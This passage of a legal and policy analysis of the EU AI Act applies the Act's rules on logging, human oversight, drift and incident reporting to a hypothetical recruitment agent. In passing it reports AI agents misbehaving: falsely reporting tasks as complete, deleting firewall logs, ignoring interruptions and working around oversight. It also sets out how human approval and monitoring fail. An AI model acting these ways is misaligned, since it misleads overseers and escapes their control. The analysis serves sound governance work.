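The software around the agent should write this log, and the result it records should come from the mail server or the bank. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed were not complete. The agent should also have no permission to edit or delete the log. According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator, guidance that six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026 gives the example of a software-patching agent with excessive permissions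 that deletes firewall logs while applying a patch.

Even a complete record of the agent's actions can miss what the people around it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Article 12 gives this argument some support, since it requires logs that help the deployer monitor operation. If a recruiter approves rejections in bulk, a log that records only "approved" does not reveal this misuse, which the provider could foresee. The log should also show whether she opened the application, for how long, and how many other rejections she approved in the same minute. Such a log also monitors the recruiter, so the employer must comply with data protection law towards her as well as the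 applicants.

Logs are much less useful when agents from several companies interact. If an applicant's AI assistant negotiates an interview date with the recruitment agent, each provider has only half of the record. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren points out that the Act requires providers to analyse such interactions but gives them no mechanism for sharing what they find. She proposes verifiable identifiers for agents and logs detailed enough to reconstruct a sequence of interactions.

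Even full logs may not be enough to establish who was at fault. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better, but they cannot analyse logs that another company does not share.

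### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

A high-risk system's design and interface must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt the system. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

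These rules do not require a person to approve every action. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 14 requires confirmation before anyone acts. Two competent people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. For all other systems, overseers need the abilities listed in Article 14 only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can therefore decide which actions need approval first, which a person can watch and stop, and which someone reviews afterwards.

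Nannini and colleagues base this choice on the findings of the risk management process. If the residual risk of an action is acceptable without prior approval, the agent may go ahead. If the risk is unacceptable because the action is irreversible, reviewing the action afterwards is not enough.

The words "appropriate and proportionate" qualify only the list of abilities, so the provider has no discretion over the basic requirement of effective oversight. A provider could reasonably drop prior approval for interview invitations, but it could not abandon oversight altogether on the grounds that it would slow the product too much.

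Article 14(3) also lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under the order of preference in Article 9(5), a built-in hold on each rejection still ranks above an instruction in the manual, where the hold is feasible.

The ability to interrupt the system is the hardest to provide. Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent placing orders or executing transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. If a recruiter presses stop after the agent has sent 150 of 400 rejections, she cannot recall the ones already sent.

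Their objection is right about the damage already done, but Article 14 does not require the system to undo it. The provider can define a safe state in which no more emails go out, the other 250 stay queued, and the recruiter sees whom the agent has already rejected. It can also make the agent send in small batches. The stop button should revoke the agent's credentials, because a message asking the model to stop may arrive late or have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents, including agents that carry on after a user tries to interrupt them and agents that return control only after a consequential action.

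Existing products vary widely in how far users can monitor and steer them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found five that users could not easily steer until the agent had finished, and five with a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. The index covers general assistants, browser agents and business platforms, so its figures describe common practice, not the number of breaches of Article 14.

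### One agent's actions, sorted by harm

Suppose the provider adds a function that reimburses candidates for travel to interviews, so the agent now reads, drafts, sends and pays. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to require approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, but generally not for reading or searching. It also recommends more scrutiny when an action affects other people, costs a lot or is new to the agent.

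*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing that takes much the same approach. Its agents read logs and documentation freely and can change files in the user's own project. They need confirmation for riskier changes and for every job they submit, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

In recruitment, reading needs more care than these designs give it, because an agent that has seen an applicant's medical note may use it in everything it does next. Asking a recruiter to approve each file would be impractical, so the permission itself has to keep the agent away from such material. The provider might arrange the controls as follows, with invented amounts and time limits:

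| Action | Harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Permission | Log entry | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read applications | Loss of privacy, which nobody can undo | Read-only access to the files for one vacancy, with no web search | File, time and vacancy | No prior approval; regular checks for unusual access |
| Draft scores and emails | Unfair ranking, correctable until somebody acts on it | Write access to score fields and drafts only | Score, reasons given, CV and model version | Recruiter sees the application beside the score; regular samples compare groups |
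| Send an invitation | A wasted trip or double booking, usually easy to correct | A fixed template, to the applicant's own address, for free calendar slots | Text, recipient, slot and server confirmation | Recruiter can cancel, and reviews afterwards |
| Send a rejection | A lost job, hard to undo once the vacancy is filled | Software requires approval, then holds the email for 24 hours | Approver, what she opened, time spent, time sent | A person approves each one |
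| Pay travel costs | Lost money or fraud, partly recoverable | At most €150, after a confirmed interview, to an account the candidate entered | Amount, payee, receipt, approver and bank confirmation | Finance staff approve payments above €50 and changed account details |

The rejection has stricter oversight than a small payment because the harm falls on the applicant, who may never learn that the agent misread her CV. The employer can absorb the loss of €50. Syed and colleagues place human resources work among uses whose failures are significant but recoverable. A mistaken rejection is recoverable only while the vacancy is open, so the 24-hour hold gives the employer time to correct it.

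The table does not cover the case where the agent invites its five top-ranked applicants and writes to nobody else, which in effect rejects the others. The software should therefore keep the vacancy open until a person has decided on every application.

The same action can also need different oversight on different occasions. Under Nannini and colleagues' approach, the software assesses each action before the agent performs it, using signals such as the model's confidence or a score close to the cut-off. If an action has to wait for approval, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on it, such as booking interviews for one vacancy while a rejection for another is on hold. This makes the employer less tempted to turn the approvals off.

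### Do people review what they approve?

The best recent measurements of how users oversee AI agents come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

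Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that oversight prevents harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In a separate sample of actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing the customer's whole system.

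Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this figure does not prove that users approve without looking. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

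Anthropic used these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk. Recruiters might be more careful with real applicants, or less careful when they have 300 to process. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that human approval works. At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would miss 86 of the 100 wrongful rejections in the earlier worked example, instead of 20.

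The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It is separate from the agent, but it is also a model, so the evidence for it is statistical too. The check missed 11% of the commands, whereas an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it.

Users were far more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. This may be partly because people disagree with plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, a recruitment provider could reasonably ask recruiters to make fewer, larger decisions, such as approving the selection criteria before the agent scores anyone. Each rejection of a candidate would still need its own review.

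A provider that relies on human approval should test how well it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. Providers need an experiment to find out how many errors reviewers catch, because a checklist can only confirm features such as the presence of an approval button.

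*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes evidence of this second kind. The paper treats an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if human approval is a formality. It proposes that the evaluator record how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them the consequences. It also recommends planting false proposals to see whether reviewers still notice them, with the software blocking these proposals before they can do harm. The recruitment provider could do this with invented applicants.

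### The overseer as "liability sponge"

The legal scholar Melanie Fink objects that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. As Nannini and colleagues report her argument, this causes other safeguards to weaken as human oversight intensifies. For example, a company that can blame the recruiter who clicked "approve" has less reason to pay for a better scoring system.

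Article 14(2) partly addresses this problem, because it directs oversight especially at risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. A recruiter's approval therefore does not excuse a scoring fault that the provider could have corrected. But this rule does not protect the recruiter from her employer, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that she will miss many errors.

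According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink assesses whether oversight is effective by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. For the recruitment agent, authority means that the overseer can refuse a proposed rejection or stop the agent without a manager's consent. To help her understand the proposal, the screen should show the application and the passages behind the score, not only the agent's summary. Her working environment depends partly on the employer, but the provider can limit how many rejections she may approve in an hour and keep proposed rejections on hold until she responds.

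A log that contains only the reviewer's name and the word "approved" is mainly evidence against her. If it also records what the screen showed, how many decisions were waiting and how much time she had, it may show that nobody could have caught the error. These measures reduce the problem Fink describes, but some errors will be invisible even to a careful reviewer with enough time. The provider should treat those errors as risks that human approval does not control.

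### What the draft standards offer

European standards are supposed to give providers more specific methods. The draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14 before the committee split these topics among three drafts. The draft prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity under Article 15, including access control for systems that use tools. According to Nannini and colleagues, both were confidential working drafts in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry. Both were still in development in October. A supporting draft, ISO/IEC 24970, specifies how to record a system's operational events for audit and traceability.

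Two other international documents cover the same subjects but create no presumption of compliance. ISO/IEC 27090 gives cybersecurity guidance that covers prompt injection but contains no testable requirements. The draft ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, which poorly describes several agents working together.

In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues connect it with a request for information, open until 9 March, that covered prompt injection, data poisoning, governance controls, and agents that meet the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. Identity management for agents was one of its six priorities. Distinct identities would help a provider issue narrow credentials and log which agent acted. However, following NIST's work would not create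 a presumption of compliance in the EU.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, concluded that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work there, want the Commission to ensure that the committee addresses agents explicitly. Their priorities include how human oversight can work for autonomous agents and how to judge accuracy in open-ended tasks. CEN and CENELEC have replied publicly that the drafters recognise the distinct challenges of agents and give them attention within a technology-neutral framework.

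The drafters' answer is most convincing for cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18282 uses the read-only email agent as an example and identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They add that major studies of attacks on agents appeared too late for the working drafts to reflect them.

There is less evidence on oversight. Nannini and colleagues infer from the scope of prEN 18229-1 that it must cover agents, but this does not establish that the standard specifies how many approvals a person can handle or how many errors she must catch. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced a guideline on Article 14. The European Commission has promised its own guidelines on the high-risk requirements, but its draft on classification gives no date for them.

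## When a system changes after release

The provider of the recruitment agent assesses one version before selling it. A year later, the provider may have rewritten the agent's instructions to its language model, the AI developer may have replaced that model, and the agent may have stored thousands of notes on how each employer likes to hire. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risk profile stays relatively stable. The Act's rule for changes after release suits a software update much better than an agent whose behaviour shifts gradually.

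### The legal test

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

For example, the company could put compliance at risk by giving the agent a web-search tool that nobody assessed. The agent could then look up applicants' private lives, a risk that the existing controls do not address. The company would change the intended purpose if it started selling the agent for choosing which employees to promote.

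It is harder to judge whether a system's purpose has changed when its use only widens. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it for every vacancy. He considers this ambiguous because recruitment remains the same listed use. However, Article 3(23) refers to the purpose that the provider assessed. If the technical file covers only entry-level retail jobs, tests on applicants for those jobs are poor evidence of how the system ranks candidates for finance director.

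It is also unclear how much a change must affect compliance to count as substantial. Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected", while the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. The recital's wording would cover many routine updates, but the article's wording prevails. Neither text addresses improvements. The Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, is more helpful. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change is substantial only if it meets three conditions: it alters the product's functions, type or performance in an unanticipated way, it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and somebody then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. An update that only improves scoring accuracy would not meet the second condition. But average accuracy can rise while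 accuracy for one group falls, so the provider has to test for that first.

A substantially modified system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The recruitment company assesses its own product, so at least until an authority asks, it also decides whether the product needs a new assessment.

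### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text on myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* page, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This rule does not cover updates written by the provider's engineers, because the system did not learn them. Article 3(23) leads to much the same result for those updates, though, because it excludes from "substantial modification" every change that the provider foresaw or planned in the assessment.

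Neither provision specifies how precise the plan must be. A provider that writes "we will improve the model from time to time" has foreseen every update without assessing any of them. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broader initial assessment costs more but avoids later ones. The sensible reading is that a provider has planned a change only if the assessment contains evidence of the change's effects or sets a test that the changed system must pass before anyone uses it.

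The US Food and Drug Administration has worked out this idea in more detail for medical devices. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

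- A description of modifications lists each planned change, and specifies whether it will happen automatically and on all devices or only some.
- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the software, test it against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

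Suppose a manufacturer sells software that finds nodules on lung scans, and plans to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The manufacturer can set aside scans with confirmed diagnoses for testing, set a minimum detection rate, and hold back any update that falls below it. The retrained software will still take in a scan and mark nodules. The agency recommends that manufacturers plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify and that keep the device within its intended use.

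The recruitment company could write a similar plan for retraining the part of its agent that scores CVs, but writing one for the whole agent would be harder. If an agent chooses among ten tools at each of six steps, adding one tool raises the maximum number of paths from 1 million to about 1.77 million, and no test set contains the right answer for every path. A better model may also take sequences of actions that its predecessor never took. The American agency reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the recruitment company would approve its own.

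A plan for an agent is most convincing if it lets some components change and keeps the others fixed. For example, it might allow new versions of the model that pass stated tests, but not new tools, wider permissions or the removal of the recruiter's approval.

### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change while it runs. The first is adaptation that the provider anticipated, such as choosing among the tools in a documented catalogue, adjusting to what a user says during a session, or retrieving new documents before answering. If the provider tested these behaviours and assessed their risks, they are part of the design and do not meet the legal test.

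Learning after deployment goes further, because the agent updates its model with data from use. For example, the recruitment agent might retrain every month on recruiters' decisions. Article 43(4) matters most here. The provider could set limits on the error rate and on differences between groups, and test each retrained version against them. Versions within the limits would not be substantial modifications. If recruiters had been rejecting older applicants unfairly and the agent learned to do the same, the change would go beyond the plan and affect compliance.

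The hardest case is unplanned drift. An agent may discover new ways to combine its tools, find ways around human oversight, or build up a memory across sessions that alters how it works. For example, the recruitment agent might note that one employer keeps hiring graduates of a particular university, and gradually score other candidates lower. The model's weights stay the same, but the stored notes are part of the system, so the better view is that the system has changed.

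Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test is a poor fit for drift. The test assumes a distinct event such as a software patch, while drift is continuous, and nobody supplies the product again when an installed agent starts behaving differently. The lack of a new supply doesn't matter under Article 43(4), which requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current deployer. But there is still no particular day on which the change happens. A provider can set a threshold in advance and treat the day the agent crosses it as the date of the change.

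When an agent drifts, restoring the version the provider assessed is often a better remedy than a new assessment. Few providers would want to certify an agent that has come to favour one university. But they can restore the earlier version only if they kept it, so Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's tool catalogue, memory and rules at regular intervals. They also cite guidance of February 2026 from the Spanish data protection authority, which says agents' memories should be separated by user and task, with strict limits on how long data stays there. If the employer empties the agent's memory every three months, drift has less time to build up.

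### When the supplier changes the model

An agent can also change when the developer of its underlying model updates that model, though the recruitment company's own code, instructions and permissions may stay the same. The company must still apply the test in Article 3(23), because the model is a component of the system and the article does not require the provider to have made the change itself. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring system with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's predictive accuracy. In his view, whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update.

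The company can expect updates to the model but can't predict their effects. Its best course is to stay on a fixed version until a new one has passed the tests in its plan. The written agreement that Article 25(4) will require between the company and its supplier could oblige the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during testing. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the company can't count on running its planned tests first, and may learn of the change from its customers.

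The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has described two ways to measure how much a modification changes a general-purpose model's behaviour. One compares abilities or individual answers directly, and the other uses indirect indicators from the modification process. The centre wanted to help determine when a modified model counts as a new model, which is a different legal question. But the recruitment company could use the direct comparison by having both versions score the same applications and checking which candidates cross the interview cut-off. The indirect indicators would help it less, because a customer rarely knows how the supplier altered the model.

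This is how the legal test would probably apply to the recruitment agent:

| Change | Did the provider foresee and assess it? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks from its documented tools and reads updated job descriptions | Yes | No |
| It retrains monthly and stays within the documented limits | Yes | No |
| It retrains monthly, and the gap between age groups exceeds the limit | No | Yes, if the provider keeps that version in use |
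| Its stored notes lead it to favour one university | No | Yes, once the effect on compliance is real, though the date is hard to fix |
| The supplier offers a new model, which passes every planned test | Yes, if the tests cover all the affected requirements | Probably not |
| The supplier replaces the model without notice | No | Yes, if compliance is affected, which the provider must find out |

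Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update widens the gap between two groups by 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but the gap grows by 2.4 points in a year. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch this, but warns that they would add to the compliance burden. A provider can avoid much of the problem by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous version.

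### When only the surroundings change

The test in Article 3(23) starts from a change to the system, but an agent may behave very differently without one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After some improvements, the agent did much better in the company's own offices. The same system, with different people around it, then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

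Schnurr describes a more serious example in a hypothetical hospital with several connected AI systems. One estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The provider of the risk estimator releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores outside the range on which its provider validated it, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has changed the alarm system, and the update to the estimator was not substantial on its own.

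Such a case probably does not count as a substantial modification of the alarm system. Its provider must still manage risks throughout the system's life and keep its accuracy at an appropriate level. For an agent that works through other companies' software, these continuing duties matter at least as much as the rule on modifications.

### What the best-known drift study measured

Nannini and colleagues support their account of drift with what they call an empirical study, Abhishek Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026). Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents work together: 412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. They ran for between 5 and 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127, and represented 3 to 18 months of use. Although all the workflows were simulated, the paper's list of limitations refers to "observation windows" and to data from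 financial services as if some had been real deployments.

Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures in four categories, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (*C*) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use (*T*) | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the settings used |
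| Coordination between agents (*I*) | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handovers, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries (*B*) | 0.20 | Length of output, new types of error, rate of human intervention |

The index is the weighted sum of the category averages:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

Rath uses the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline. He recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts drift as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

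In the simulations, the index fell below 0.85, an earlier warning level, after a median of 73 interactions. The decline accelerated from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Workflows that had drifted below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks and needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 87.3% and 0.31 for stable workflows. Rath simulated three remedies: summarising old history, steering work away from unstable agents, and giving agents examples from the baseline period. Together they reduced drift by 81.5%.

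These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they cannot show how often or how fast deployed agents drift. Some are also partly circular, because human intervention and conflicts between agents are among the twelve measures in the index. Workflows with a low index will therefore tend to have more of both.

The index would be a risky alarm for a provider to copy unchanged. If an agent's use of tools became completely unstable while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold:

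0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.75

An agent could therefore abandon its usual tools without setting off the alarm. The index also falls when behaviour changes for the better, and it does not measure discrimination. The twelve measures are still a useful starting point for deciding what to monitor, provided each has its own limit.

### Does untraceable drift bar an agent from the market?

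Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot be lawfully placed on the EU market. They argue that the provider must be able to show that the agent stays within the range the provider assessed, because the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring depend on this. A provider cannot show this if it cannot detect when the agent leaves that range. They add the engineering claim that a provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary random variation unless it can define and replay the agent's tool choices, memory updates and rules.

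The legal premise is sound because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the system continues to comply. The conclusion follows almost by definition, since "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the departure. The main dispute is over how many agents this describes, which would be most of them if the engineering claim is correct.

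A provider can reply that ordinary variation may lie within the range it has assessed. A language model might give the same CV 71 points on Monday and 74 on Tuesday. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness, and Article 15 does not require identical outputs. If the provider has tested how much scores vary and found that this rarely changes who gets an interview, it need not explain every difference. It can look for drift by comparing results over time, without replaying past decisions. Some controls also work however the model behaves, such as software that blocks any rejection that lacks a recorded approval.

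How well this reply works depends partly on how many errors there are to count. In the earlier worked example, the agent handled 20,000 applications a year and wrongly proposed to reject 0.5% of them, or about 8 a month. With random variation, the monthly count would normally fall between 3 and 14. If the error rate doubled, the count would exceed 14 in about seven months out of ten, so a provider that could identify the errors would soon notice the change.

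But only 2,000 of those applicants are over 55. At the same error rate, the agent would wrongly propose to reject fewer than one of them a month on average, and a count of 3 would be unremarkable. If the error rate doubled for this group alone, the count would exceed 3 in fewer than one month in ten, so the provider could miss serious age discrimination for a long time. It would need a more sensitive method, such as a weekly test with a large set of invented applications that differ only in the candidate's age.

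Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct, but it covers fewer agents than their engineering claim implies. It applies where compliance depends on behaviour that the provider can neither measure well enough nor restrict from outside the model. This is very likely the case for an agent that freely rewrites its own memory and picks up new tools, but not necessarily for one with a fixed list of tools, a limited memory and regular tests.

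The paper is wrong about the timing. It calls the essential requirements "already binding" and presents its conclusion as current law, but when it was written in April 2026, the high-risk requirements were not due to apply until August. Elsewhere it refers more carefully to systems marketed "after the applicable dates". The requirements have since been postponed, as recital 40 of the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union explains, so they do not keep a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts off the market before December 2027.

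The requirements may not cover drift even after they take effect, because systems already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Accumulated memory changes what an agent does, but it is not clear that this counts as a change in design. An exempt agent could therefore drift for years, and a provider that redesigned it to stop the drift could lose the exemption.

### Monitoring after sale

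Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, the duty that best fits the hospital example. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities.

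The provider must base this work on a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to set a compulsory template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their organisation. If the template is published on that date, a provider of recruitment software will have three months to use it before the provider's duties begin.

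Articles 43, 72 and 73 probably have nothing to apply to until the dates when the Act's postponed sections take effect. Recital 40 does not expressly postpone these articles, but they concern high-risk systems, and the classification rule in Article 6 is in one of the postponed sections.

Good monitoring could reveal most of the changes described above. A jump in scores on a particular day suggests a new model, and a gradual shift in one employer's results suggests accumulated memory. More frequent calls to a rarely used tool may mean that the agent has found a new way of working. The provider should also record the agent's attempts that its software blocked, because they show how the agent would behave if a limit failed.

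Monitoring is weakest where nobody finds out whether a decision was right. Employers rarely learn that a rejected applicant would have been excellent, so their feedback will mostly concern the people they interviewed. An agent could get steadily worse at judging the other applicants while customer satisfaction stayed high. The provider therefore has to look for these errors itself, for example by having experienced recruiters reassess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the agent's scores.

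### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred. Under Article 3(49), these are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

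| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If the provider does not yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

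The 2026 amendments kept these deadlines but changed who receives some of the reports. A provider reports to the AI Office, with exceptions for certain sectors, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office also receives reports about systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The recruitment company rents its model from an unrelated developer, so it would normally report to a national authority. If that developer sold its own recruitment agent, it would report to the AI Office.

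Incident reports work best for sudden and visible harm, such as an agent that emails hundreds of applicants' medical notes to the wrong people. They are much less likely to reveal drift, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell that the agent has begun to mark down everyone over 55. The provider may see the pattern in its monitoring data, and if the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, that discovery can start the 15-day period. Providers do not have to report near misses, so an authority will not hear about a mass rejection that the software stopped in time.

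Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If an agent keeps a memory, just leaving it running could overwrite the notes needed to explain what went wrong. The provider should therefore suspend the agent and save a copy of its memory, instructions and permissions before trying to reproduce the fault.

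## Duties on makers of general-purpose models

The recruitment company rents its language model from a developer that may also supply banks, hospitals and games studios. That developer must do the risk management, logging and oversight work of Articles 9 to 15 only if it sells a high-risk system of its own. Its duties as a model maker began on 2 August 2025 and depend mainly on what its model can do.

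### Why a model's purpose cannot set the standard

The provider of a high-risk system uses the system's intended purpose to decide which harms to look for and which error rates to measure. The developer of a language model has no such purpose to start from, because the same model can rank nurses, debug a payroll program and translate a lease, and the developer may never learn what each customer uses it for. Declaring that the model is for "any text task" would not solve this, because nobody can measure wrongful rejections until someone has decided that the model will reject applicants, for which jobs and with what safeguards.

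Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of abilities, regardless of how the developer markets it, whereas marketing helps determine a system's intended purpose. The European Parliament's research service says the Act regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities.

### Information for companies that build on a model

Article 53 covers general-purpose models of every size. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text as amended in 2026, which requires the developer to:

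- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give information and documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

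The recruitment company benefits most from the documentation for builders, because it cannot inspect the model. But the developer may protect its trade secrets, and Article 53 does not require it to test the model for any particular use. The company might learn from the documents that the model handles long texts badly, but still have to test for itself whether the model undervalues experience gained abroad.

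A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, does not have to prepare documentation for authorities or builders unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk of a model helping thousands of amateurs break into hospital networks would fit this definition, unlike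 the risk of one employer ranking applicants unfairly.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models. According to a recital on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page, the criteria include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, so a smaller model that works well as an agent could qualify.

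Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify how dangerous a model may be, but a code of practice adds a procedure in which the developer sets that limit.

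### A code that binds only its signatories

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and those that do not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

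Following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised standard can do. The European Parliament's research service reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for these models. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The Code's detailed procedures therefore bind only the companies that sign it.

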